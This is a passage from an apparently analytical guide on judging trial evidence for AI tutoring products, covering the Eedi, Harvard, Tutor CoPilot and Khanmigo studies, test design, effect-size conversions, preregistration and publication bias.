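Another number in the release looks like an arithmetic mistake. McKee and colleagues report that tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's messages with no edits or changes of one or two characters, but Eedi gave 82.3 percent. Tutors left 74.4 percent of messages untouched, while 5.5 percent of their edits changed one character and 2.4 percent changed two. The three figures add up to exactly 82.3, but the last two are shares of the edits, which were only a quarter of the messages.

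The AI came with instructions to teach by asking questions rather than giving answers, while the human tutors, by Barton's account, tended to find the misconception and fix it quickly. Groot's working hypothesis is that this difference explains the result. If so, human tutors with the same instructions and as much time might have done equally well. A study arm with such tutors would have tested that. Some tutors picked up the AI's style of questioning, which may have improved their sessions and made the measured difference too small.

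The trial also paired LearnLM with human tutors, so no student used it on its own. Eedi's chief executive nevertheless spoke of proof that AI can match one-to-one teaching, and Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* concluded that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". Of the tutors' edits, 44 percent adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept questioning students who had already understood and wanted to move on. The tutors also corrected factual mistakes, which were rare, at five in 3,617 messages. No More Marking's largely admiring *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* estimates that an unsupervised student using the AI tutor in every mathematics lesson would meet about 12 such mistakes a year.

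The narrowest claim is that, when students made a mistake, a teacher working from LearnLM's drafts helped them about as well as a teacher working alone, and possibly better on the next topic. The advantage over hints is clearer, at 10.1 points on the next unit (4.6 to 15.4). But the published analysis does not appear to account for counting the same students many times, so that interval is probably too narrow. A conversation also takes longer than reading a hint, and these students had one hour a week on the platform, so success per mistake leaves out the questions they had no time to attempt.

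### Eedi's second trial

A test at the end of term would capture that cost, and Eedi's second trial with Google DeepMind has one. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 students in ten UK schools. Each student stays in one of four arms throughout:

1. prewritten explanations and practice;
2. supervised AI that receives the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception;
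3. the same supervised AI with the student's learning history as well;
4. a human tutor without AI.

The main outcome is the score on Star Maths, a standardised test made by another company, Renaissance. Comparing the second and third arms shows what the student's history adds, and comparing the second and fourth shows whether a tutor does better with the AI than without it. Tutors rotate between arms from day to day, so they may again use the AI's methods in their own sessions. There is still no arm in which the AI teaches without a human checking its messages.

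The trial that Brazão (2026) registered for Eedi, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, may be too small to detect modest differences. Its target was 1,200 students, and Brazão expected a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI arms. For either AI arm against human tutors, the standard formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.17 SD, or 0.15 SD if the extra students joined the arms in proportion. Both figures assume, as Brazão did, that earlier scores explain half the variation. If the trial finds no significant difference, AI-assisted tutors could still be 0.1 SD better or worse than tutors alone.

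Groot predicted that the prewritten material would come last and hoped that the AI with the student's history would come first. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, and Barton later wrote that they were due by September. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### The Harvard physics course

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested a tutor they had built for their own introductory physics course at Harvard. Each of the 194 students took one lesson at home with the tutor and one in a class built around problems and discussion, in random order. Students gained more than twice as much from the tutor, typically in less time.

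Good active teaching is a demanding comparison, and swapping the groups prevented stronger students from all ending up on one side. But students using the tutor also worked at home, alone and at their own pace. The instructors had written the sequence of questions and given the model worked solutions, so it didn't have to solve the physics itself. A third group, working at home through the same questions with prewritten feedback, would have shown how much the AI contributed.

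The design supports the claim that, in two lessons, Harvard students learned more from this tutor, which their own instructors had prepared, than from those instructors' classes. The paper's title makes a claim about AI tutoring in general, and McKee and colleagues cite the study among evidence that generative AI can offer effective instruction. A school that buys a general-purpose tutor does not get the Harvard instructors' preparation.

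### Tutor CoPilot

Tutor CoPilot suggests replies for human tutors to send to students, but does not teach students itself. Tutors can edit the suggestions or ask for others. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial that the tool's Stanford developers ran with FEV Tutor, an online tutoring company, from March to May 2024. They randomly assigned 388 tutors to have access to the tool and 395 to work without it. The 1,013 students were in nine schools in a southern US district.

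Students whose tutors had access to the tool passed 66 percent of their end-of-lesson quizzes, compared with 62 percent for the other students. Among students of lower-rated tutors, the figures were 65 and 56 percent, so students of better-rated tutors must have gained less than four points. The tool would therefore look more or less effective depending on which tutors a company employs.

Both groups of tutors taught by chat on the same platform, which makes this a cleaner test of adding AI than the Harvard study. But the tutors with access to the AI were also trained to use it, and they more often asked students to explain their thinking. Training the other tutors to ask for explanations, without the software, would show whether the AI was necessary. The model cost about $20 per tutor a year, not including the tutor's salary.

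The evidence supports the claim that access to Tutor CoPilot helped FEV's tutors get more students to pass a quiz at the end of the lesson. Stanford SCALE concluded more broadly that AI within live tutoring can improve "student academic outcomes". The trial was not designed to measure effects on the state's end-of-year test, and it can't show how students would do with AI but no human tutor.

### When the product changes

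FEV Tutor had stopped operating by January 2025, so schools can't buy the service that the Stanford researchers tested. More often, a product keeps its name but changes. A trial result applies to a particular model, set of instructions and interface. McKee and colleagues tested a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by the time they published, they were advising anyone repeating the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Sierra Leone, Google changed the model during the trial.

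The interface can matter more than the model. Barton writes that Eedi is moving towards AI that runs independently, with a human called in when a conversation goes off track. The 2025 results depended on a human checking every message, and this change would remove that check even if the model stayed the same.

Vendors can reply that newer models should do better, so an older result is a minimum. They have a point, since models have improved fast and trials are slow. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of cause and effect in November, up from 20 in March, but the update covered only papers published up to June. Yet a better model helps only if the old one was holding students back. In the Eedi trial, the tutor rarely got the mathematics wrong, but many students were impatient. In Tennessee, students seldom wrote to the tutor when they made mistakes,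 so a better model would have had few chances to help them.

When a vendor releases a new version, it could test the argument by keeping a randomly chosen group of students on the old one for a term, with the same lessons and interface. Both groups would then take the same independent test without the tutor. If earlier scores explain half the variation in test scores, detecting an improvement of 0.1 SD would take about 800 students in each group, and detecting 0.05 SD would take about 3,100. Those numbers are large for a university team but not for a platform with hundreds of thousands of users.

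Without such a test, a buyer should assume that the new version could be more or less effective than the old one. A vendor that dismisses a disappointing trial because the model was old can't consistently cite a favourable trial of an equally old model to sell the new one.

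## Who wrote the test and what its scores mean

A fair comparison group is of little use if only one group has studied what is on the test. In a 2001 study, Mitchell and Fox evaluated Daisy Quest, a program that teaches young children to pick out the sounds in words, by testing children on those skills. Children who used the program scored 0.85 SD higher than children who had spent the time on mathematics and drawing software, but 0.46 SD lower than children whose teacher had taught the same skills without a computer. Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, use the study to warn about tests of material that only one group has studied. The 0.85 SD difference mostly shows that children who practise a skill do better at it than children who have not studied it.

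The overlap between the test and the tutor is usually subtle, as when a vendor's staff write questions on whatever the tutor teaches. A familiar format can also raise scores, because students who have answered hundreds of questions in the vendor's style lose less time working out what to do. And a narrow test is easier to improve on than a broad one, since a few weeks of practice can cover most of it.

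Who wrote the test is only a rough guide to these problems. Slavin and Madden point out that a standardised algebra test would be just as one-sided if only the tutored students had started algebra. They would accept a developer's own test if both groups had studied the same content and differed only in how they learned it. The same test can also be independent in one trial but not in another. Star Maths is a sensible choice for Eedi's second trial, but the practice program Accelerated Math uses Star tests to check progress, so students who use that program would already be used to them.

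### How large the gap is

In 2016 Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters made as on independent tests, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). Effects were also roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones, so a comparison across studies can confuse the influence of who made the test with that of trial size.

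Comparing two tests taken by the same students avoids that problem. Slavin and Madden found five mathematics studies that allowed this comparison. The average effect was 0.43 SD on tests of content that only the treated group had studied and −0.03 SD on the other tests. In five reading studies, the corresponding averages were 0.52 SD and 0.06 SD.

Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) made a much larger comparison, covering 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes by EdCentral's count. They separated tests written by the product's developer or the study's researchers from independent tests, which they divided into broad tests of a subject and narrow tests of one part of it. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports that, within the same study, they found effects 0.24 to 0.32 SD larger on the developers'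 and researchers' tests. That difference is about as large as the whole 0.25 SD effect in the invented claim. Wolf and Harbatkin could not explain it by study quality, how schools ran the programmes or which students took part. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things.

Gilbert and Soland looked for the cause of the gap in students' answers to individual questions, using 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials. If a programme makes children better readers in general, they should do somewhat better on nearly every question. If it mostly teaches them specific things on the test, the gains should be concentrated in a few questions. Gains did vary more from question to question on the researchers' own tests. Adjusting for this variation, however, cut the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, or about 15 percent.

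Other estimates attribute more of the gap to this. In an earlier version of the paper, which used fewer trials and a slightly different adjustment, the gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.15 SD after adjustment. Halpin, who works on the same problem, attributes 68 percent of a 0.25 SD gap to effects on particular questions. It is therefore much clearer that the gap exists than what causes it.

A single question can greatly change a trial's measured effect. In one vocabulary trial, children gained more than 3 standard deviations (SD) on the word "settle", compared with an average of about 0.5 SD, although the lessons reportedly hadn't taught that word. In another trial that Gilbert and Soland cite, dropping one question cut the effect by 40 percent. A vendor that holds students' answers could easily publish the gain on each question, and a buyer could then see whether a few questions produced the result.

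Most of this evidence comes from programmes without a language model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools studies of university students, found no significant difference in effects between types of measurement tool. The gap may be smaller in those studies, or too few of them may have used each type of tool to detect it.

### When a close-fitting test is the right one

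Vendors have a good reason to write their own tests, because a broad test can miss real learning. Suppose a tutor teaches only ratio for six weeks. On a 20-question ratio test, the tutored students average 12 and the comparison students 10. With an SD of 4, the effect is 0.5 SD. Both groups then take a 50-question general mathematics test with five ratio questions. The tutored students again score 10 percentage points higher on the ratio questions, but that adds only half a mark to their average. If the SD is 10 marks, the effect is 0.05 SD, which a trial with 400 students in each group would probably fail to detect.

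A test at the wrong level can also hide progress. Rossiter and colleagues describe a reading programme in Uttar Pradesh, India, in which 1,725 children could not identify letters at the start. By the end, 810 of them could identify letters and another 311 could read words. A test of reading speed would have recorded no progress for those 1,121 children, because they could not yet read a passage.

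Publishing both results solves most of this problem. A school that saw only the 0.05 on the broad test might drop a tutor that teaches ratio well, and one that saw only the 0.5 on the ratio test might expect a large rise in its state test scores. The broad test can also show losses in other topics. If the ratio sessions replaced geometry lessons, the ratio test would show the gain in ratio but miss any loss in geometry.

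The two figures should stay separate. Their average is 0.275 SD, which describes neither test but is above the What Works Clearinghouse's 0.25 mark. Slavin and Madden criticised the Clearinghouse for averaging results this way in its 2008 reviews. They gave the example of a study in which Latin lessons raised scores by 2.0 SD in Latin but not at all in English vocabulary. The average, 1.0 SD, would mislead anyone assessing ways to teach English vocabulary.

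### Scores with the tutor and scores without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) is the best-known warning about scores earned with AI help. It reports a preregistered trial in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems on it and then took an exam without books, laptops or AI.

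The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had their course books and notes. A second had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to act as a tutor. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also received the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. It was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

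| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The scores for the AI groups add the estimated differences to the average of the group with books and notes.)

GPT Base students did 48 percent better during practice than the comparison group, which used books and notes, but 17 percent worse on the exam, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor students did 127 percent better during practice, but their exam scores were indistinguishable from the comparison group's.

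A vendor reporting only practice scores could have claimed an effect of about 1.3 SD for GPT Tutor. The effect on the exam later in the same session was −0.01 SD (interval roughly −0.11 to 0.08). The safeguards therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but the trial is not evidence that GPT Tutor taught students more than their books did.

Teachers had matched each exam question to a similar practice problem. The exam was still fair to all three groups because they had worked on the same problems. Outside graders marked the papers so that teachers' expectations could not influence the scores.

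GPT-4 was unreliable at math by current standards. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Those errors do not seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores, since students did not do detectably worse on exam questions where the model had tended to get the reasoning wrong on the matching practice problem. The researchers thought it more likely that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", as their most common message was a request for the answer. A more accurate model would not solve that problem and could make copying more tempting.

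Students were also poor judges of what they had learned. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. Vendors often quote surveys in which students say a tutor helped them, and this trial is a good reason to give such surveys little weight.

These results come from an exam that students took within minutes of practicing. They could have been different a month later, when students in every group would have forgotten some of the material. Few studies of AI tutors include a delayed test, and the results from 2026 are inconclusive. The Tennessee chatbot experiment described earlier found only a slight benefit after a week, and the estimate was imprecise. FutureEd presents *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, as part of growing evidence that students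 let AI do the thinking that would have taught them something. That evidence raises concerns about how students use AI for schoolwork, but it doesn't establish how much they remember after working with a tutor that withholds answers.

An end-of-term test partly substitutes for a delayed test, because students will have done much of the practice weeks earlier. The effects of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in Oreopoulos and Low's Khanmigo trial are therefore more informative about retention than a much larger effect on an end-of-lesson quiz.

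### The same gain with a different spread of scores

Even an independent test taken without help can give a misleading effect size, because the SD depends on which students took the test. The five marks that came to 0.25 SD in the earlier example would be 0.5 SD if all the students came from one ability set, where scores are closer together and the SD might be 10 marks.

Rossiter and colleagues found an extreme case in two programmes for young readers that used the same reading test. In Kenya, children in the programme read 45 words a minute and the comparison children read 31, a gain of 14 words. In Uganda the gain was about two words. But 96 percent of the Ugandan comparison children scored zero for reading speed, so the standard deviation (SD) of their scores was only 4, against 29 in Kenya. Dividing each gain by its SD gives 0.48 for Kenya's 14 words and 0.5 for Uganda's two. A gain of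 two words in Kenya would have been 0.07 SD. Across all the studies they compared, a gain of one word a minute equalled between 0.03 and 0.55 SD.

The choice of SD can also make a product seem to work especially well for one group. In another set of Kenyan results, first graders in ordinary schools answered 0.38 more comprehension questions correctly out of five, and second graders answered 0.32 more. Dividing these gains by the SD for each grade and type of school gives effects of 0.58 and 0.35 SD, while dividing by the SD for the whole comparison group gives 0.35 and 0.29. Much of the first graders' apparent advantage came from the smaller SD in their grade.

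The scoring method can also change the size of the effect. Rossiter and colleagues cite a study in which the same answers gave an effect of 0.32 SD when researchers added up the marks and 0.66 SD when they used a statistical model of question difficulty. Readers can spot such differences only if they have the raw scores, and just 23 percent of the papers reviewed gave effects in both raw and standardised form.

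### Days and years of learning

Because SDs are hard to picture, reports often convert them into days or years of learning. The conversion divides the effect by the amount students typically gain in a year, so the result depends on which students are used as the benchmark.

In its 2015 report on online charter schools, CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, equated 0.25 SD with 180 school days, a full American school year. Google DeepMind (2026) equates almost the same effect, 0.258 SD in its Sierra Leone trial, with 1.2 to 1.7 years.

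CREDO's benchmark seems to come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which the US government gives to samples of students. Eighth-grade students score about 1 SD higher than fourth-grade students, or 0.25 SD for each of the four years. CREDO has published few details of the calculation, and the 2012 paper it referred its critics to doesn't mention days of learning. By its 2023 study of charter schools, CREDO was counting 5.78 days of learning for every 0.01 SD, which makes 0.25 SD about 145 days.

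Google's conversion implies that students gain only 0.15 to 0.215 standard deviations a year, which Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* describes as typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The range closely matches a 2019 World Bank estimate by David Evans and Fei Yuan of 0.15 to 0.21, but their estimate was for literacy and Google's trial was in mathematics.

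| Benchmark | Typical gain in a year | What 0.258 SD becomes |
|---|---|---|
| CREDO, 2015 | 0.25 SD | 1.0 years |
| CREDO, 2023 | 0.31 SD | 0.8 years |
| Google, 2026 | 0.15 to 0.215 SD | 1.2 to 1.7 years |

As with Alpha School's growth multiples, the same effect looks bigger where students normally learn less. In a school where students gained only 0.05 SD a year, 0.258 SD would equal more than five years of progress. That may be a fair way to compare a tutor with the schooling those students would otherwise get, but it doesn't mean they worked through five years of the curriculum. Students in Sierra Leone didn't cover more than a year's mathematics in eight weeks either. Google describes gains in topics such as fractions, exponents and prime numbers.

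Converting an effect into days or years of learning can also make a very small effect sound substantial. CREDO's 2023 study reported that typical charter school students gained six extra days of learning in mathematics, which is about 0.01 SD at the study's own conversion rate. Readers can't interpret a number of years unless the vendor gives the benchmark (the effect size counted as one year), which they can multiply by the number of years to recover the effect size.

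### What to ask about a test

1. Who wrote it? If the vendor or the researchers did, ask how the same students did on a test that neither had a hand in.
2. How much of it had each group studied? The vendor should be able to list the topics on the test and show when the comparison classes covered them. Ask too whether the questions look like the ones in the product.
3. Who marked it, and did they know which students had the tutor? This matters little for multiple choice but a good deal for essays and written working. If a language model did the marking, ask whether it was the one behind the tutor, since it may favour answers in the style it taught.
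4. How long after the last session did students take it? A quiz at the end of a lesson can't show what they will remember at the end of term.
5. Could students use AI during the test? That includes the tutor itself and any other chatbot within reach, so an unsupervised test at home is weak evidence even if the vendor switched the tutor off.
6. What were the raw scores? Ask for each group's average and SD, the maximum mark, and which group's SD the vendor used to calculate the effect size.

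## How trial registrations and published reports come to differ

A vendor that measures enough things will probably find one that improved, even if its tutor is useless. Suppose it tests ten unrelated outcomes, from fractions to attendance, and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, and the vendor can then announce that result.

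A vendor that measures ten outcomes can report whichever one looks best. If the tutor has no effect and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 40 percent. Real outcomes overlap, since students who are good at fractions tend to be good at algebra, so the actual chance is somewhat lower. Preregistration prevents this by making the vendor name its main outcome before anyone knows the results. The chance of a false success on that outcome is 5 percent, and readers can see that the vendor measured nine others. Choices about which students to count and how to calculate the results create the same problem. Two tests, three rules for excluding students and two ways of adjusting for earlier scores give 12 possible results from a single trial.

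Registration can't fix a poor design, though. A vendor could register and follow a plan to compare its keenest users with everyone else on its own quiz.

### Missing, late and vague registrations

Education has had its own trial registry since 2018, when the US government's education research institute announced the Registry of Efficacy and Effectiveness Studies (IES, 2018). But a vendor that pays for its own trial can usually skip registration, and nobody seems to have counted how many AI tutoring trials are registered. Registration can be very rare in neighbouring fields. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole, 2024) found that 192 papers, about 2 percent of those published in six journals from 2011 to 2022, were preregistered.

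A registration filed after the scores are in gives little protection, because the researchers may already know which outcome worked. A vague registration is not much better, because if the main outcome is "achievement in mathematics", the vendor can later choose among the state test, a commercial test and its own quiz.

The best evidence on vague plans comes from economics. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. P-hacking tends to leave too many results just past the threshold for significance. The working-paper version covered 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Registered studies showed much the same signs of p-hacking as unregistered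 ones, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less.

*Preregistration in practice* reports similarly disappointing results in psychology, based on a comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, but they more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed.

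Neither comparison was randomised. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, which would make the plans look more effective than they are. Psychologists may also register the ideas they are most confident in, which would hide a real benefit of registration. Still, a buyer should give a vendor credit for a detailed plan but very little for just calling a study "preregistered".

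### Changes between the plan and the report

Suppose a vendor registers a trial with 400 students and names the state test as the main outcome. The effect of assignment to the tutor is 0.02 SD. The published report instead gives an effect of 0.18 SD on the vendor's end-of-unit test, among the 310 students who finished the course. Every number in the report may be correct, but the vendor has changed both the sample and the main outcome, and has dropped the analysis it promised.

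A report can depart from its registered plan and still call itself preregistered. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a psychology paper whose abstract called the study "pre-registered". The study did have a registration, but the paper's statistical evidence did not come from the registered plan, and the paper didn't mention this. The post also points out that outsiders could find the mismatch because the plan was registered. In autism research, Poole checked a sample of preregistered papers and found that only 28 percent either followed their analysis plan or disclosed every departure from it.

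In education, researchers have studied dropped outcomes by comparing doctoral dissertations with the journal articles based on them. A dissertation usually contains everything the student measured, while an article has less room and needs editors' approval. Pigott, Polanin and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome-Reporting Bias in Education Research*, found that articles were 30 percent more likely to omit an outcome if it was not statistically significant, and that the odds of publication were 2.41 times as high for a significant outcome. A 2024 replication in the journal *Remedial and Special Education* found a smaller ratio of 1.48, according to a summary in the replication database FORRT.

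*Gray (Literature) Matters* made the same comparison for social psychology dissertations defended between 1999 and 2017. Nearly half of the studies had something added, dropped or altered between dissertation and publication. Hypotheses that the data fully supported were three times as likely to be published as unsupported ones.

These were mostly young academics with no product to sell. Their omissions show that selective reporting doesn't require a commercial motive, though they don't show how often vendors do the same.

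### How to compare a registration with a report

1. Find the registry entry. The paper's acknowledgements or methods section usually gives a trial number. If not, search for the product and the researchers in the AEA RCT Registry, the Open Science Framework and REES, the education registry, which is free but requires an account.
2. Open the version history. In the AEA registry, a citation ending in "2.0" means that there is an earlier version to read. Compare the last version filed before data collection with the current one.
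3. Put the dates in order: first registration, start of the trial, each round of testing, upload of the analysis plan, and publication. Check the plan's date separately, because researchers can attach a late plan to an early registration.
4. Compare the sample. Note the planned and final numbers of schools, clusters and students, and the rules for excluding any of them.
5. Compare the main outcome, including the exact test, when students took it and the units of the score.
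6. Compare the main calculation. It may have changed from the effect of assignment to the effect of use, or from one year to two.
7. Mark each registered outcome as reported, pending or missing. Then work backwards from the paper's headline figure and check whether it was in the plan at all.

### The Khanmigo trial

The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo is a useful test of this procedure because the vendor neither funded nor designed it. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), dates from April 2024, about three months before the programme began. Oreopoulos updated the entry and attached an analysis plan on 14 May 2026 (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*).

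| | Registry entry | Analysis plan, May 2026 | Paper, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | "about 20", 22 or about 50, in different places | 20 | 18 |
| Clusters | 66 | 56 | 53 |
| Programme | Ends May 2025, with results a year later | Two school years | Two school years |
| Main outcomes | Mathematics and English scores | Mathematics on MAP and on the state test | Mathematics on MAP, with the state test pending |
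| Main calculation | Not specified in detail | Effect of assignment on MAP percentile rank each term | The same |

The largest unexplained change is the omission of English. The entry lists English scores as a main outcome and describes practice in both subjects, but the plan and the paper cover only mathematics. This may be because the programme as delivered replaced the mathematics part of the remedial sessions, so there was little reason to expect better English. But Oreopoulos and Low had students' English scores, which they used to check that the groups were alike at the start of each term. Without a short table of English results, a reader can't rule out that the paper reports the more favourable of two main outcomes. With two independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is about 10 percent instead of 5.

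The entry also listed student surveys about satisfaction and attitudes among its main outcomes, though only as something the researchers aimed to collect, and the paper has no survey results.

The analysis plan that the paper calls the study's "pre-registration" was uploaded on 14 May 2026. According to the paper's calendar, the last round of MAP testing had ended six days earlier, although the plan describes data collection for that term as still under way. Scores from the other four terms were already available, and the plan includes tables of how many students in each group had scores and how much they had used the software. Oreopoulos and Low wrote that they had settled the exclusions before analysing outcomes and had done their sample-size calculations without comparing the two groups' results. Nothing suggests that this is untrue, but the upload date can't confirm it.

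The largest effect, 0.074 SD, came in the final term, whose data the researchers were still collecting when they wrote the plan. The estimates for the four earlier terms ranged from 0.005 to 0.038 SD. This counts in the researchers' favour, because if they had chosen their method to make the scores they already had look better, the largest effect would more likely have been in one of the earlier terms.

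The main calculation matches the plan. Assignment to Khanmigo raised students' scores by 1.26 percentile ranks a term, which is just significant at the 5 percent level. The paper also reports an alternative calculation from the plan, which narrowly misses that level. The better-known annual figures of 0.06 and 0.08 SD have a lower status because the plan classed yearly MAP gains as descriptive. The 0.14 SD that Khan emphasised comes from an analysis the plan does not list. The listed analyses scale the effect by practice and use of the tutor, but not by time spent in the programme. The annual and 0.14 SD figures are not necessarily wrong, but the researchers had more freedom in choosing how to calculate them.

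### Justified changes and hidden ones

Some changes to a registered plan are unavoidable. One Tennessee school was closing and gave all its students access to the programme in the second year, leaving no comparison group. At another, East Lake Academy, staff moved extra students into the tutored grade. Oreopoulos and Low left East Lake out and disclosed this, then estimated which students would have been in the original groups. Including those students changed the effect per term only from 0.040 to 0.043 SD.

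The paper is less thorough about a third school, Tyner Middle Academy. The plan excluded it only from the second year, but the paper excludes it from both. The paper discloses the change and attributes it to staffing problems that had left the school without a working remedial programme throughout. Comparing the plan's tables with the paper's shows that the change removed 207 of the 1,308 students with first-term scores, or about one in six. According to the plan, an average of 51 of Tyner's 68 tutored students were using the software that term. The exclusion may still be right, since the other grades needed working sessions too. But the paper doesn't give an estimate with Tyner included, so readers can't tell whether the exclusion affected the result.

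A change deserves more trust if the researchers made it before seeing results, recorded the date and the reason, and reported the original analysis as well. Readers can also ask whether the researchers would have made the same change if the result had been reversed. They would drop a school that is closing whatever the result, but they would have no reason to switch from the state test to the vendor's quiz if the state test result had been good.

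Researchers can also plan for a change in a trial's design. *AI Tutoring After Mistakes*, in the AEA RCT Registry, registers a yearlong trial of NUMI, the practice program with a chatbot that Oreopoulos and colleagues built. If a voice version is ready by 15 January 2028, the second half of the trial will randomly assign students to voice or text. If not, students will swap between having the AI tutor and not having it. The researchers must record which design they use in an amendment to the registry. This is a sensible way to study a product that keeps changing, because it stops them from choosing the design that suits the first half's results.

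Willroth and Atherton (2024) point out that researchers have no standard way of reporting departures from a registration. Some publish a separate list, and others mention changes at various points in the article, where readers can easily miss them. Funders can impose stricter rules. The Education Endowment Foundation's planning template for studies without random assignment (EEF, 2025) requires evaluators to justify any change to the population, outcomes or study period, and to agree it with the foundation and the delivery team, if there is one. In a study of a commercial tutor, that could give the vendor a say in changing the main outcome, so a buyer should ask who requested any change.

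### Trials that never report

Registrations and published reports differ most when a trial ends without any published result. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) looked for a result for each hypothesis in trials that had been entered in the AEA registry eight to nine years earlier. They found none for 58 percent of the hypotheses. Of the results they did find, 64 percent were null (not statistically significant), so economists evidently do publish many disappointing results.

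The researchers then ran an experiment on the trials' authors. A general reminder to report did not make more results available, but an email showing which results were missing for each hypothesis raised the share available by about 6 percentage points. The newly reported results were null about as often as the earlier ones. Authors also explained 653 missing results. The programme had failed or never started in 18 percent of cases, and it had run but produced no data in 31 percent. Another 20 percent were still awaiting analysis, and the sample was too small in 19 percent. A missing result is therefore weak evidence of a bad one, although an author with something to hide could choose not to reply.

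*Characterizing the File Drawer* (Bergman and Chowanajin, 2026) provides the closest evidence from education. Bergman and Chowanajin looked for every randomised trial of programmes that text, call or message parents about their children's schooling, and found 82, of which 24 had never been written up. For test scores, they estimated that researchers write up 87 percent of statistically significant results and 75 percent of the others. The gap was wider for attendance, at 99 and 74 percent, but that estimate rests on fewer trials.

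The test-score rates would distort the evidence only slightly. If 30 of 100 trials had significant results, about 26 of those and 52 of the other 70 would be written up. A reader would see a success rate of 33 percent instead of 30. But if a vendor wrote up only 20 percent of its insignificant results, the reader would see 26 successes and 14 failures, a success rate of 65 percent. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for vendors. Some funders avoid the problem by requiring trials to be registered in advance and published whatever the result. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) examined trials from two such funders, one in England and one in the United States.

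Research on generative AI in education shows signs of a much bigger distortion. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and coauthors combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 reviews that each pooled many studies, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Methods for detecting this bias usually look at small studies, whose results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If the low results are missing, researchers have probably not published them. Small studies can also have larger effects for other reasons, such as tests that closely fit the product, so the size of the bias is less certain than its existence. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, believes the work casts serious doubt on many reviews of the field.

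A prominent review pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had a "large positive" effect on students' performance, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. A reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no evidence of an effect after allowing for missing studies. The publisher retracted the review on 22 April 2026. GovTech reports that the notice referred only to "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", so publication bias may not have been the reason. Most of this research concerns AI in general rather than vendors' tutors, but a vendor that cites "dozens of studies" may be citing the same skewed collection.

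### How to search for a vendor's missing trials

A reviewer can search each registry for the vendor, the product and any earlier product names, then for researchers who have worked with the company. Many entries won't name the vendor in the title, so it helps to try general terms such as "AI tutor" and "chatbot" as well. The reviewer can then list every trial whose planned end date has passed and look for a report under its trial number, title and each researcher's name.

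The registry's status field is unreliable. The Khanmigo entry was still marked "In development" in May 2026, after nearly two years of teaching. Bergman and Chowanajin also searched 16 funders' grant databases, followed up with funders named in acknowledgements, and emailed researchers. A buyer can do a smaller version of this search in an afternoon by checking the foundations that support the vendor.

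A trial that ended six months ago may still be under analysis, but one that ended three years ago needs an explanation if an outcome is still missing. When writing to the researchers, it helps to name the missing outcome and ask what happened to it. In the experiment by Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues, 76 percent of authors replied to the email that listed specific results without offering further help, compared with 51 percent for the general reminder.

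A buyer can't use these methods to find trials that the vendor never registered and nobody else funded. To learn about those, the buyer has to ask the vendor for a written list of every trial and pilot it has started, with the number of students and the result of each.

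## A worked comparison: Google's Sierra Leone trial as registered and as reported

Google and its partners registered their Sierra Leone trial before lessons began, amended the registration after the lessons ended, and then published a report with 18 appendix tables. Readers can therefore check most of what they planned against what they reported.

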